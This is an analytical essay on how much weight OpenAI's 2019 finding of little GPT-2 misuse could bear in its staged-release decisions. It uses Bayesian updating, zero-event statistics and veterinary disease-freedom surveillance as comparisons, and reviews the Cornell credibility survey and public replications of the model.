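The rule is easiest to state in odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

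odds after a null result = odds before × (1 − *s*).

The factor 1 − *s* is the likelihood ratio. If *p* is the prior probability of misuse, the posterior probability is *p*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *ps*).

| Sensitivity | Posterior from a prior of 10% | From 30% | From 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10% | 29% | 59% |
| 0.3 | 7% | 23% | 51% |
| 0.6 | 4% | 15% | 38% |
| 0.95 | 1% | 2% | 7% |

People who start from different priors still disagree after hearing the same null result. Someone who thought in February 2019 that misuse was likely could accept everything OpenAI reported and still think it fairly likely in November.

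Assuming no false alarms makes little difference here. If the developer would have wrongly reported misuse in 10% of the cases where there was none, the likelihood ratio rises from 0.4 to 0.4/0.9, or 0.44. It matters more that *s* covers every step, including the decision about what to take seriously. A developer that sees a real plan for misuse and dismisses it as idle talk has missed it, just like one that never read the forum.

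OpenAI did see a few explicit public plans for misuse. Suppose such plans appear in 80% of cases with misuse and 50% of cases without it, since some planners never act. Seeing them multiplies the odds of misuse by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6. If this evidence is independent of the finding of no misuse, the posterior of 15% goes back up to about 22%. OpenAI may have had good reasons to discount the plans, but a reader who has not seen them cannot set the factor to 1.

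Repeating a search helps only if the second search could catch what the first one missed. If two independent searches, each with a sensitivity of 0.6, both found nothing, the odds of misuse would fall to 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, of their original value, and a prior of 30% would fall to about 6%. But OpenAI's follow-up monitoring also relied on public discussion, so it would have missed the same people who never posted.

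### Misuse that had not started yet

Misuse takes time to appear because people have to learn about a new model, build something with it and find a target. The rule so far ignores this delay and treats misuse as either present or absent while the developer is looking. Weiss sent his first comment to the Medicaid agency 36 weeks after OpenAI released the model he used. Solaiman and colleagues found it reassuring that misusers would need time to put GPT-2 bots to work, but the same delay means that an early search is likely to find nothing whether or not harm is coming.

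Suppose that if misuse is going to happen, it starts after a year on average, and that the chance of it starting in a given week, if it hasn't already, is always the same. The probability that it starts within *t* weeks is then 1 − e^(−*t*/52), which is about 19% for the eleven weeks between OpenAI's August and November releases.

Of the 1,000 imagined releases, 300 eventually lead to misuse. In about 57 of these, the misuse starts within eleven weeks. With a sensitivity of 0.6, the developer detects it in 34 and misses it in 23. In the other 243, misuse has not started yet. The developer therefore finds nothing in 966 of the 1,000 cases, and 266 of those eventually involve misuse. After a finding of no misuse, the probability of eventual misuse is 27.5%, close to the original 30%.

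| Length of the search | Share of eventual misuse that has started | Posterior from a prior of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 11 weeks | 19% | 27.5% |
| 16 weeks | 26% | 26.5% |
| 38 weeks, from the first GPT-2 release to the last | 52% | 23% |
| Two years | 86% | 17% |

Even these figures overstate the monitoring's ability to detect misuse, because they assume that the developer has its full chance of noticing misuse as soon as it starts. Under that assumption, a phishing campaign that began on the Friday before an announcement would have a 60% chance of having been noticed.

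Most of the remaining 27.5% is misuse that has not started, and only about 2.4 percentage points are misuse the developer has missed. Better detectors and more staff would therefore have improved the estimate only slightly. Waiting longer would have helped more, but each extra month would also have kept the larger model from people with good uses for it.

The average delay of a year before misuse starts is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. If the average were a month, eleven weeks would cover about 92% of misuse and the posterior would be 16%. A teenager who wants to flood a comment section probably starts in the first week or loses interest. A propaganda office probably takes longer, because it has to test the model, get approval and change how its staff work.

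### The missing denominator

Estimating how common misuse of GPT-2 was among people capable of it requires knowing how many such people there were, as well as how many misused it. Zero cases among ten capable people is much weaker evidence that misuse was rare than zero among ten thousand.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand published the usual answer in 1983 in a medical journal. It's called the rule of three: if an event has not happened in *n* independent trials, one can be 95% confident that its rate is at most about 3/*n*. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, sets out the derivation. If the event has probability *r* each time, the probability of *n* trials without it is (1 − *r*)^*n*. The highest rate reasonably compatible with the data is the one at which this probability falls to 5%, which gives

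*r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 in the rule of three comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Eypasch was writing for surgeons, who were then publishing series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. By the rule, some of these series were compatible with rates as high as 4 in 1,000, and others with rates as high as 12 in 100.

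*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) works through an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand. An existing contrast agent, a substance that makes tissue show up on scans, causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. None of the first 167 patients given a new agent has a reaction. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/167, or 1.8%, so the new agent might still cause serious reactions twelve times as often as the old one.

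Suppose 1,000 people had GPT-2, the ability to misuse it and some reason to. If OpenAI would have seen every case of misuse, finding none puts the rate below about 0.3%, or three people. If it would have seen only one case in ten, the limit rises to about 3%, or 30 people.

Nobody knew how many people might misuse GPT-2. Solaiman and colleagues sorted them into tiers but did not estimate the size of any tier. A rate of misuse can't be calculated without knowing the size of the group. If one case in ten were visible, finding none would put the upper limit on the rate at about 30% for a group of 100 people and 0.03% for a group of 100,000.

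In both groups, however, the limit on the number of misusers is about 30, because the size of the group cancels out. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the sensitivity, the share of cases that OpenAI would have seen. Sensitivity is therefore a more important unknown than group size for estimating the total amount of misuse. A sensitivity of 0.05 would allow for about 60 misusers, but not 600. So even poor monitoring gives some support to OpenAI's narrower claim that it had found no large-scale misuse, provided that the misusers were in places where OpenAI could have seen them.

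The rule also assumes that the trials are independent, which is roughly true of patients who receive an injection, but people with a language model copy each other. One person who publishes a good script for writing spam may lead fifty others to send spam within a week, so the likely outcomes are almost no misuse or a lot of it. A thousand potential misusers who are all waiting for the same script are therefore closer to one trial than to a thousand.

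Winkler and colleagues also object that the rule ignores prior knowledge. A doctor would expect the new contrast agent to be about as risky as the old one. Starting from that expectation, and from a 95% probability that the new risk is less than five times the old one, they get an upper limit of 0.11% after the 167 patients, compared with the rule's 1.8%. Starting without an opinion doesn't avoid the problem, because statisticians have several ways to express having no opinion. After 20 patients without a reaction, these give upper limits from almost zero to 13%.

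When there are few data and no events, an estimate depends heavily on prior knowledge. For GPT-2, OpenAI's conversations with security experts about who would want such a tool may therefore have deserved more weight than its reading of forums. Those conversations belong in the prior, though, and counting them again as part of the finding of no misuse would use the same evidence twice.

### How vets show that a disease is absent

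Vets face the same problem as OpenAI when a country wants to sell cattle as free of a disease. They cannot test every animal, their tests sometimes miss infections, and careless vets will find few sick cattle even if many are infected. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024) describes the task as "quantifying the evidence of absence from the absence of evidence".

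To decide whether a country is free of a disease, vets start by assuming that the disease is present. They choose a low level of infection, called the design prevalence, and calculate how likely their surveillance would be to find at least one case at that level. They accept that the country is free only if surveillance finds nothing and would very probably have found a case, so a country cannot qualify by doing less surveillance. In the trial of 100 patients, by contrast, the researchers assumed that the two treatments were equal until somebody showed a difference.

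The monitoring's sensitivity depends on the design prevalence, because OpenAI was more likely to notice at least one misuser if there were many than if there were few. If it had an independent 5% chance of noticing each misuser, it would notice at least one of ten about 40% of the time, and at least one of 60 about 95% of the time.

*Evaluation of temporal surveillance system sensitivity and freedom from bovine viral diarrhea*, a study of Danish dairy herds, uses two design prevalences because infection is harder to detect when fewer herds have it. It uses 0.2% of herds to estimate the probability that infected herds were rare, and 0.02% to estimate the probability that there were none. Its formula applies the same updating rule but gives the probability of freedom from infection instead of the probability of infection. With a 30% prior probability of infection and a sensitivity of 0.6, the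 probability of freedom is 85%, which leaves 15% for infection.

To estimate the sensitivity, vets draw a scenario tree, a diagram of every step between an infection and its discovery, with a probability for each step. Martin and colleagues introduced the method in *Demonstrating freedom from disease using multiple complex data sources*, which also explains how to combine several kinds of surveillance without counting overlapping ones twice. *Combining information from surveys of several species* applied the method to a dangerous fox tapeworm in Sweden, Finland and Norway, using surveys of up to five animal populations. The researchers could assume there were no false alarms because every suspicious result was followed up.

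Much disease surveillance is passive, meaning that vets wait for farmers to report sick animals. *Comparative assessment of passive surveillance in disease-free and endemic situation*, a study of brucellosis in Switzerland and in Bosnia and Herzegovina, follows a case from visible symptoms through notification and reporting to testing. OpenAI's forum reading was similar, since it too had to wait for someone to show signs. With invented probabilities, the chain for a GPT-2 misuser might look like this:

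| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| The misuser mentions the project in public | 0.5 |
| The post is in a place that OpenAI reads | 0.4 |
| OpenAI's staff see the post | 0.5 |
| They recognise it as serious | 0.8 |
| All four | 0.08 |

The four probabilities multiply to a sensitivity of only 0.08, though none of them is especially low. With that sensitivity, a finding of no misuse would lower a 30% prior probability of misuse only to 28%. For the sensitivity to reach 0.6, each of the four steps would have to succeed nearly nine times in ten.

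Vets publish estimates of how likely their testing was to detect a disease, even when the estimates are low. *Monitoring of chronic wasting disease (CWD) (IV)*, a European Food Safety Authority report on a fatal brain disease of deer, gives these estimates for farmed red deer in each country. For Sweden the probability is 13% if 1% of the animals on an infected farm have a detectable infection, and 43% if 5% do. For Poland the figures are 7% and 14%. With these figures, a reader can tell that finding no cases on Poland's deer farms would be weak evidence that the disease is absent.

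Some diseases, like new misuse, can go undetected for a long time. Sheep with classical scrapie, another brain disease, show no signs for years, and vets cannot test for it in living animals. *Evaluation of the application of Slovenia*, an assessment by the same European authority, explains that EU law therefore no longer calls countries "free" of scrapie and instead refers to a negligible risk. A country keeps its official status as free of brucellosis in cattle if at least 99.8% of its herds are demonstrably free of it, according to *Evaluation of the cost-effectiveness of bovine brucellosis surveillance in a disease-free country*. The study tested whether surveillance could detect the disease even when fewer than 0.2% of herds were infected, which would give a country some warning before it lost the status.

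A declaration that animals are free of disease also goes out of date. According to Meletis and colleagues, vets update the probability of freedom from disease each period to allow for the risk that somebody has brought in an infected animal. The conditions for misusing GPT-2 changed too, for example when Woolf published the fine-tuning code that Weiss later used. If each such change brings a 5% chance that someone starts to misuse the model, a 15% posterior probability of misuse rises to 19% after one change. OpenAI repeated its August findings in November, so part of its null result was some months old when it released the 1.5B model.

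### What OpenAI would have had to report

Before claiming that a population is free of a disease, a vet has to define a case, the population, the period and the design prevalence, which is the prevalence the surveillance is meant to detect. If no cases are found, the vet uses the sensitivity of the surveillance and the prior probability of freedom to calculate how likely the claim is to be true. OpenAI's report could have covered the same six points.

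| What a reader needs | What it would mean for GPT-2 | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|---|
| Case definition | Which acts count as misuse | Several wordings, from "direct misuse" to "large-scale misuse" |
| Population | How many people could misuse the model and might want to | Three tiers, without numbers |
| Period | When the search began and ended | That discussion had fallen by the May release, and that monitoring continued |
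| Design prevalence | How many misusers would be too many | Nothing |
| Sensitivity | How likely the search was to notice that many | That states are harder to monitor |
| Prior | How likely misuse seemed before the search | Concerns, without probabilities |

The sensitivity would have been the hardest to supply, but OpenAI could have estimated part of it from its own staff. Suppose two employees read the same forums separately. One finds ten posts about misusing GPT-2, the other finds eight, and four of the posts are the same. The second reader has found 40% of the first reader's posts. If the two readers' chances of finding a post are independent, the second reader's eight posts are about 40% of all those on the forums, which makes about 20 in total. Together the two have found 14, or 70%. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. The method covers only posts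 that a reader could find, so it would estimate one step of the chain and leave out the private emails.

Vets can make this kind of estimate more easily than OpenAI could, because they have a list of herds, tests with known error rates and farmers who must by law report certain diseases. OpenAI would have had to guess most of the numbers in its chain, and a guessed sensitivity may look more scientific than it is. Even so, a range would have been useful. If OpenAI had said that it would probably have noticed a beginner's spam tool and almost certainly not a state's phishing emails, with a rough figure for each, readers could have worked out how little its failure to find misuse by states should change their estimates.

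### Where the null result carried weight

OpenAI's failure to find misuse was much stronger evidence about low-skilled actors than about state hackers. Beginners ask for help in public, boast and try to recruit others, and they are likely to start soon after a release if they start at all. With a sensitivity of 0.6 and an average delay of a month, a null result after eleven weeks cuts a prior of 30% roughly in half. OpenAI also knew its search could detect beginners, because it had found their discussions and a few of their plans. It had no similar evidence that it could detect a state's hackers.

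OpenAI's firmest conclusion from the monitoring covered only the two lower tiers, which it judged a less immediate threat than it had thought. The evidence supports this conclusion well because it concerns only the direction in which the estimate moved. Showing that the estimate should fall requires a sensitivity clearly above zero, but doesn't require knowing the prior or how many people were involved.

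Weiss was also a novice but did not need to ask for help, so the sensitivity was probably not close to 1 even for beginners. His single case is a reason to prefer an estimate of 0.6 over one of 0.95.

OpenAI's phrase "minimal evidence of misuse" covers all the tiers, so a null result lowers the estimate less than it would for beginners alone. Suppose one group of beginners and one state each have an independent 30% chance of misusing the model. The probability that at least one of them misuses it is 51%. A null result with a sensitivity of 0.6 for the beginners and 0.05 for the state lowers this to 39%, and most of the remaining probability comes from the state.

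## Whether a finding about a smaller model applies to a larger one

OpenAI could monitor only the models that the public already had, but each release decision concerned a model the public did not have yet. To get from one to the other, someone has to reason roughly like this:

1. OpenAI saw almost no misuse of the released model.
2. So there was little misuse of it.
3. The next model offers a misuser little that the released one does not.
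4. So people will rarely misuse the next model either.

OpenAI's monitoring was too insensitive to establish that there was little misuse. But even if perfect monitoring had shown that nobody misused the 774M model between August and November 2019, whether anyone would misuse the 1.5B model would still depend on how much more useful it was for misuse.

In their November report, Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that it was "unclear how to compare the misusability of two large language models", especially once people fine-tune them. Their example was GROVER, which generates believable news more reliably than GPT-2 because it was trained on news articles. GPT-2 was trained on more varied text, which could make it easier to misuse in other ways.

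### Why misusers may ignore a weak model

OpenAI thought a model's size affected its risk. In May it judged the 355M model riskier than the 124M but much less risky than the 1.5B. In November, in the same paragraph that reported no strong evidence of misuse, OpenAI wrote that people were more likely to misuse text generators "if their outputs become more reliable and coherent". If that is right, people might not misuse a weak model even if they would misuse a stronger one.

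Suppose a propaganda office employs writers who need 30 minutes per article, and that checking a generated article takes three minutes. If one generated article in 20 is usable, the office spends an hour checking for each one it can publish, so it keeps its writers. If a larger model produces one usable article in five, the checking time falls to 15 minutes and the office switches to the model. A gradual improvement in the model has taken the office from not using it to using it for every article. Someone who watched the office while only the weaker model was public would have seen no misuse.

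Finding no misuse of one model can leave the estimated probability that the next one is dangerous almost unchanged. Suppose there is a 30% probability that the next model is dangerous, meaning that people would seriously misuse it, and that if it is, there is only a 10% probability that anyone would have misused the model before it. In 1,000 such cases, 300 of the next models are dangerous, and 30 of these follow a model that was misused. The other 270 do not, and neither do the 700 harmless ones. After a finding of no misuse, the probability of danger is therefore 270 out of 970, or about 28%, even though the monitoring in this example detects all misuse.

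The same updating rule applies when a warning is missing because misusers held back rather than because OpenAI overlooked them. If either can happen, the probability of a warning is the probability that misusers act multiplied by the probability that OpenAI notices them if they do.

| Probability that a dangerous next model would have led to misuse one stage earlier | Posterior from a prior of 30%, perfect monitoring | Posterior if monitoring notices 60% of misuse |
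|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 28% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 23% |
| 0.8 | 8% | 18% |

The value of 0.1 may be too low for two models of similar size, because misusers have different break-even points. An office whose staff write English slowly, at 90 minutes per article, would save time with a model that gets one article in 20 right. If the 1.5B model was going to be popular with propagandists, some of them would probably have started on the 774M. This is a good argument for releasing models in stages, but only if the stages are close in size. The 1.5B model has about twelve times as many parameters as the 124M, so a lack of interest in the smallest model is weak evidence about the largest.

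### How big the last step was

OpenAI did have evidence about the size of the last step, from a survey that Kreps and McCain ran at Cornell in October 2019. For each of the 355M, 774M and 1.5B models, they showed about 200 online workers one story each that the model had written. Every story continued the same opening sentence, from a New York Times report on the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, and nobody picked out the better ones. Readers gave their story separate ratings from 1 to 4 for how believable, accurate and clear it was, and the researchers converted the sum to a credibility score from 1 to 10.

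| Model | Mean credibility score | Gain over the model before |
|---|---|---|
| 355M | 6.07 | – |
| 774M | 6.72 | 0.65 |
| 1.5B | 6.91 | 0.19 |

Each step up in model size roughly doubled the number of parameters. If the conversion simply shifted the sums, which run from 3 to 12, a gain of 0.19 would result if one reader in five raised one of the three ratings by one step. OpenAI wrote that the results made it more inclined to release the 1.5B model, because the increase in credibility over the 774M model seemed low.

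The comparison of the 774M and 1.5B models supported the claim that the larger was only slightly more convincing. Monitoring forums, however thoroughly, could not have measured that difference.

The evidence is weaker than the averages suggest. Kreps and McCain found no statistically significant difference between the two largest models, but they expected one to appear with more respondents. The appendix to *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (2020), the published version of the study, gives reliability statistics that imply a standard deviation of about 1.9 points in the scores, so the margin of error on the difference is about 0.4 points either way. The true difference could therefore be anything from a small drop to a gain of nearly 0.6, which is about as large as the measured gain from the 355M to the 774M. By the same calculation, the survey does not quite establish that the gain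 between the two largest models was smaller than the gain before it.

The researchers also tested the models one after another, each with a new group of readers, instead of assigning readers to models at random. College graduates made up 58% of the 355M group and 64% of the 1.5B group. In another of their experiments, graduates generally believed the stories less, so the survey may slightly understate how much the larger models improved.

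Average scores matter less to someone who generates many stories and publishes only the best. The 1.5B model received a score of 9 or 10 from 38 readers, compared with 28 for the 774M, and Solaiman and colleagues concluded that the 1.5B model improved more on the best stories than on typical ones. But each person read a different story, so a high score could reflect a good story or a generous reader. In the earlier survey of hand-picked stories, readers found those from the 355M model credible about 66% of the time and those from the two larger models about 75% of the time.

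Kreps, McCain and Brundage, who published the study, disclosed that Brundage worked for OpenAI and that OpenAI had provided early access to GPT-2 under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI also generated the stories. This doesn't make the scores wrong, but the evidence that the last step was small did not come from a fully independent source.

The survey took place less than three weeks before the final release, so OpenAI could not have relied on it when it released the 774M model in August. At that point OpenAI had only the first Cornell results, in which readers found GPT-2's articles almost as credible as real ones, and it wrote that findings like these made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models". The October survey suggested that the 774M model had been a larger step up in credibility than the 1.5B model. Since most of OpenAI's forum findings concern only the two smallest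 models, the relevant gain is the 0.84 points from the 355M model to the 1.5B, more than four times the 0.19 that OpenAI cited.

### What the credibility scores leave out

The survey tested one kind of misuse, fake news in English, on one topic. It did not cover phishing emails, fake product reviews or messages written in somebody else's name, and a model that helps little with one kind of misuse may help a lot with another.

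The score was also a poor measure of accuracy, which improved most. According to Solaiman and colleagues, accuracy varied more between the model sizes than believability or clarity did, but readers cared more about believability. One reader of a 355M story noticed that it described two nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea, while a reader of another story by the same model thought it "very well researched". Mistakes could matter much more in a phishing email, because a customer may notice that it names the wrong branch of their bank.

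Larger models may also write better in other languages. When OpenAI's staff gave GPT-2 a sentence in Bangla, the 1.5B model replied in Bangla or a related language more often than the 774M model did. Much of the output was strings of characters that formed no words, so it was not yet useful for propaganda. However, the survey could not have detected an improvement of this kind.

The survey also didn't measure the effect of volume, since each reader saw just one story. Someone who wants to drown out a discussion doesn't need any single text to be convincing. In Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head to head with the New York Times*, the Cornell researchers described a tactic of producing so much noise that citizens stop listening, and warned that GPT-2 could greatly increase it. A small model may suit this tactic better than a large one, because it writes faster on the same computer.

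A later case shows that a change in volume can matter even when credibility stays the same. PsyPost's *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility* describes a study of DC Weekly, a propaganda site that copied articles from elsewhere until it began rewriting them with GPT-3 in September 2023. The researchers collected nearly 23,000 of its stories and dated the change using fragments of prompts that the operators had left in the text. After the change, the site published more without becoming less credible. A study that only compared readers' ratings of the articles before and after would have found little difference and missed the increase in output.

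Kreps, McCain and Brundage found that reading generated stories did little to change people's views on policy. A model could therefore score a point higher for credibility without giving a propagandist much more influence.

### If a fine-tuned small model is good enough

All the stories in the Cornell survey came from the models as OpenAI had trained them. But a misuser can fine-tune a model first, and this may matter more than its size. David Adelani's team used the smallest model, the 124M, to write fake reviews that people found convincing, and Weiss's Medicaid comments came from the same model. Researchers at Middlebury found that fine-tuning on a narrow set of texts tended to make GPT-2's output seem more human.

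The smallest model may therefore already have been good enough for short texts in a familiar style. In that case, misusers had no reason to wait for a larger one, and a lack of misuse is much better evidence about the next release. In the example above, the probability of an early warning would be closer to 0.8 than to 0.1, and with perfect monitoring a prior of 30% would fall to 8%.

OpenAI was least likely to notice the texts for which a larger model helps less. A long fake news article is easier to find because its author wants the public to read it, but a larger model helps more with that kind of text. OpenAI's finding about one model therefore applied best to the next for the kinds of misuse OpenAI was least able to detect.

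If the 124M model was good enough for spam, the lack of visible misuse needs another explanation. Spammers may have been content with their templates, they may not have heard of GPT-2, or some may have been using it without anyone noticing. Only the last would mean that the monitoring had failed, but all three would be consistent with what OpenAI reported.

A larger model can also be less of an advantage to people who lack the equipment to fine-tune it. Branwen needed borrowed processors to fine-tune the 1.5B model, so a spammer with one gaming computer might have got more out of a fine-tuned 774M model than out of the 1.5B model without fine-tuning.

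Measuring this would have required a different experiment. Solaiman and colleagues suggested comparing the time and expertise people need, with and without a model, to produce a given amount of text of a certain quality. OpenAI could have given ten people a fine-tuned 124M model and ten others a fine-tuned 1.5B model, asked each for 100 passable reviews, and timed them. Weiss read 2,082 comments to get his 1,001 usable ones. If a larger model had raised the usable share to three quarters, he would have had to read only about 1,335, saving about two hours at ten seconds each. That would have been convenient, but it would hardly have decided whether he went ahead.

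### When other people's models were already public

By the end of August 2019, OpenAI was no longer the only source of models like GPT-2, contrary to the assumption in the argument so far.

| Developer | Size | What became public in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Connor Leahy, a student in Munich | Copy of the 1.5B | Nothing: he planned to publish it but changed his mind after talking to researchers |
| AI21 Labs, a start-up | Several sizes | Only a 345M version, matching the GPT-2 model then public |
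| NVIDIA, the chip maker | 8.3B | The code, and the weights of a smaller model |
| Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, students at Brown University | 1.5B | The weights |

When OpenAI released the 774M model on 20 August, it said it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that nobody had yet published a model of the largest size. It had incomplete knowledge of these projects because researchers tend to keep unfinished work private. A group that had secretly built a copy could have misused it regardless of what OpenAI released.

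Gokaslan and Cohen published their replication of GPT-2 within days. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, describes how two master's students with no experience of language modelling built it. They adapted the code for GROVER and rebuilt OpenAI's training text by following links from Reddit, as OpenAI had done. They put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided. On most tests, their model had a similar perplexity to GPT-2, meaning it predicted real text about as well. They argued that OpenAI's strategy depended on such models being hard to replicate, and that very many people could do what they had done.

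They also published the training text. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reports that the dataset was attracting new interest during the chatbot boom. Replication has become much cheaper. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) linked to instructions for training a model like the 124M from scratch in 90 minutes for $20.

Misusers could not download NVIDIA's model, and training one like it was far beyond a spammer's means but not a government's. NVIDIA's *MegatronLM* reports that the company used 512 graphics processors, and *Megatron-LM* (2019), NVIDIA's paper on the project, reports that the training took 9.2 days. Larger versions of the model also did better on standard tests. On one that asks for the last word of a short passage, the 2.5B model was right 61.5% of the time and the 8.3B model 66.5%. So the small difference in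 the Cornell survey is not a sign that language models in general had stopped improving with size.

Once the Brown students had published their weights, withholding the 1.5B model no longer kept a model of that size away from misusers. The effect of releasing it then depended on how much OpenAI's version would add to the one they could already download. OpenAI's version was better known, so more people would try it, and it may have written somewhat better. Gokaslan and Cohen compared the models' perplexities but did not test how convincing readers found the text, so the difference in quality for a misuser is unknown.

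The copy also made it harder to interpret a lack of misuse of the 774M model, because someone who wanted the best free text generator in September could have downloaded the copy instead. But the copy offered a more direct test than anything OpenAI had released. For about ten weeks the public had a 1.5B model, and anyone who monitored its use would not have needed to reason from a smaller model to a larger one. Solaiman and colleagues mentioned the copy in their November report but did not say whether OpenAI had looked for misuse of it. They wrote that they had seen no significant action towards misusing language models in general, which would include the copy if OpenAI's staff had searched for it.

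Misuse also became harder to trace to a particular release. If an online shop had discovered a ring of fake reviewers in October, their reviews might have come from GPT-2, from the Brown students' copy, or from CTRL, which the software company Salesforce had released and which users could steer towards writing reviews. A detector would not have shown which model the reviewers had used. Solaiman and colleagues cite researchers at Facebook who found that detectors worked well on text from similar models with similar training data, and much worse when the training data differed. A detector built for GPT-2 would probably have flagged the copy's text without distinguishing it from GPT-2's, and might have missed CTRL's altogether.

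Counting cases of GPT-2 misuse after each stage was therefore no longer a good way to measure the effect of OpenAI's decisions. OpenAI could have found no cases because misusers preferred another model. It could also have found a case that would have happened even if OpenAI had released nothing, because the person responsible would have used the copy.

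## What the finding could justify in the decision to release

By November 2019 OpenAI's search for misuse had produced a null result, but the search's sensitivity was unknown, and most of the result concerned models smaller than the one OpenAI was about to publish. Whether such a result is good enough depends on how the developer uses it. Monitoring can serve as an alarm, which stops the next release if misuse turns up, or as a permit, which allows the next release if none does. A cheap smoke detector is an alarm, and it is worth having even if it misses half of all fires. A pressure test on a new gas pipe is a permit, because the supplier turns on the gas only after the pipe has held, so a test that missed half of all leaks would be unacceptable.

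### How OpenAI used its monitoring

When OpenAI released the 355M model in May, it hoped that research on bias, detection and misuse would "give us the confidence to publish larger models in a timely manner", which made confidence a condition for further releases. In August, it warned that malicious use of the 774M model could change its plans, which meant the next release would go ahead if nothing happened. In November, Solaiman and colleagues wrote that minimal evidence of misuse had "contributed to our confidence" in the releases, again treating the monitoring as a reason to release, though only one of several.

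An alarm can be useful even when monitoring is very poor. Suppose that 300 of the same 1,000 imagined releases have misuse, and that the developer notices it in only 5% of those and wrongly reports it in 1% of the releases that have none.

| What the developer reports | Releases with misuse | Releases without | Share with misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 15 | 7 | 68% |
| Nothing | 285 | 693 | 29% |

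A report of misuse more than doubles the original estimate of 30%, so it is a good reason to pause and investigate. The developer misses 285 of 300 cases of misuse, but it is no worse off than it would have been without monitoring, as long as it doesn't take a lack of reports as reassurance.

Using the finding as a permit to publish relies on the second row. Suppose the developer will publish only if the probability of misuse is at most *t*, and the prior probability is *p*. Ignoring false alarms, a null result lowers the probability to *t* or below only if the monitoring's sensitivity is at least (*p* − *t*) / (*p*(1 − *t*)).

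| Prior | Sensitivity needed to reach 10% | Sensitivity needed to reach 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| 30% | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| 60% | 0.93 | 0.96 |

Reducing a prior of 30% to 10% takes a sensitivity of 0.74, more than even the fairly generous 0.6 assumed earlier for beginners. The developer also has to know its sensitivity to tell whether it has reached 0.74. If misuse starts after a year on average, as in the earlier example, even a developer who noticed every case immediately would have to wait about 70 weeks to reach that sensitivity, and OpenAI waited eleven.

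### The missing threshold

In May OpenAI promised to share its "heuristics for release decisions" at the six-month mark. In its August announcement, OpenAI did not specify how much misuse would delay the 1.5B model, so readers could not tell whether one spam tool would be enough or whether it would take a campaign that made the news.

Weiss's Medicaid comments show how much the August warning left to OpenAI's discretion. The warning did not strictly cover him, because he used the 124M model and meant no harm. But the pauses between releases were meant to let people learn about effects like this, so a looser reading would include him. If OpenAI had known of the comments, it could have delayed the release or gone ahead without contradicting what it had announced.

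There were some reasons not to publish a threshold. Someone who wanted to delay the release could have staged a case of misuse to meet it, and nobody in 2019 knew how much misuse to expect from a new language model. But OpenAI could have given its research partners a threshold in confidence, which would have committed OpenAI to it without showing outsiders what kind of misuse to stage.

The lack of a threshold matters more because nobody can recall published weights. If OpenAI had wrongly held the model back, it could have released it a month later, and others would have lost a month's useful work. This difference is a good reason to demand more evidence before publishing than before waiting. On its own, though, it would justify waiting forever, so the developer also has to learn something by waiting. Under the earlier assumptions, eleven weeks of monitoring moved an estimate of 30% by less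 than three percentage points, so OpenAI would not have learned much from another eleven weeks of the same monitoring either.

### Whether the decision needed the finding

OpenAI gave several other grounds for publishing the 1.5B model, and most of them would stand if it had never monitored anything.

| What OpenAI had found or argued | Direction for the 1.5B model |
|---|---|
| Readers found the 1.5B model's stories only slightly more credible than the 774M's | Release |
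| Others had published larger models, and motivated groups could build their own | Release |
| People were putting GPT-2 to good uses | Release |
| The weights would help researchers study detection | Release |
| Middlebury's researchers could fine-tune GPT-2 to write extremist propaganda | Caution |
| OpenAI had seen minimal evidence of misuse | Release, weakly |

People had found good uses for GPT-2 by August 2019. MIT Technology Review listed code completion, grammar help and question-answering systems for medical assistance. But only the two smallest models had been public for long by then, so these uses, like the misuse, are uncertain evidence of how much more people would do with a large model.

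OpenAI could justify the November release without the null result. Gokaslan and Cohen had put a model of the same size online in August, so waiting longer could prevent little harm. OpenAI wrote that larger models had come out since August, but that it had kept to its plan to give the community "a test case of a full staged release process", so by its own account at least part of the remaining delay was meant to demonstrate staged release.

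The August decision to release the 774M model is less well supported than the November decision. The Brown students' copy was not yet public, so OpenAI could point only to groups that were able to build such a model. The results it had from Cornell by then made it more cautious. The finding on misuse therefore carried more weight among the reasons for release than it did in November, although OpenAI had gathered it from the 124M and 355M models.

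If a bank had traced a phishing campaign to the 774M model in October 2019, OpenAI might well have released the 1.5B model anyway, and reasonably. Withholding it would not have taken the 774M model from the phishers, and they could have downloaded the Brown copy if they wanted something larger. By then OpenAI could prevent very little by withholding the model, so its monitoring had lost most of its value as a warning.

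### What outsiders made of it

Outsiders mostly argued about whether OpenAI should have withheld the models at all. MIT Technology Review collected several opinions in August. Peter Eckersley, research director at the Partnership on AI, an industry and research body that included OpenAI, called the staged release "a useful experiment" because it had brought people together to debate how to publish risky research. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, argued that the field would need historical examples of handling high-stakes research and that OpenAI was producing one.

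Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought staged release had not been particularly useful for GPT-2, since others could easily replicate the model, but that it might set a useful precedent. Oren Etzioni headed the Allen Institute for AI, which had released its own GROVER model in stages. He praised OpenAI's intention but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

Vanya Cohen, one of the two Brown students, had the most specific objection. He argued that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because large language models were the best tools for recognising their own text. OpenAI's results only partly support him. Its best detector was built on RoBERTa, a different model, and researchers could train other detectors on the sample outputs it had published. However, researchers needed the weights to study text from fine-tuned versions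 of the largest model, and Weiss's comments suggest that fine-tuned text was the kind to worry about. In November OpenAI said it was publishing the code and weights to help with detection, which was close to Cohen's argument.

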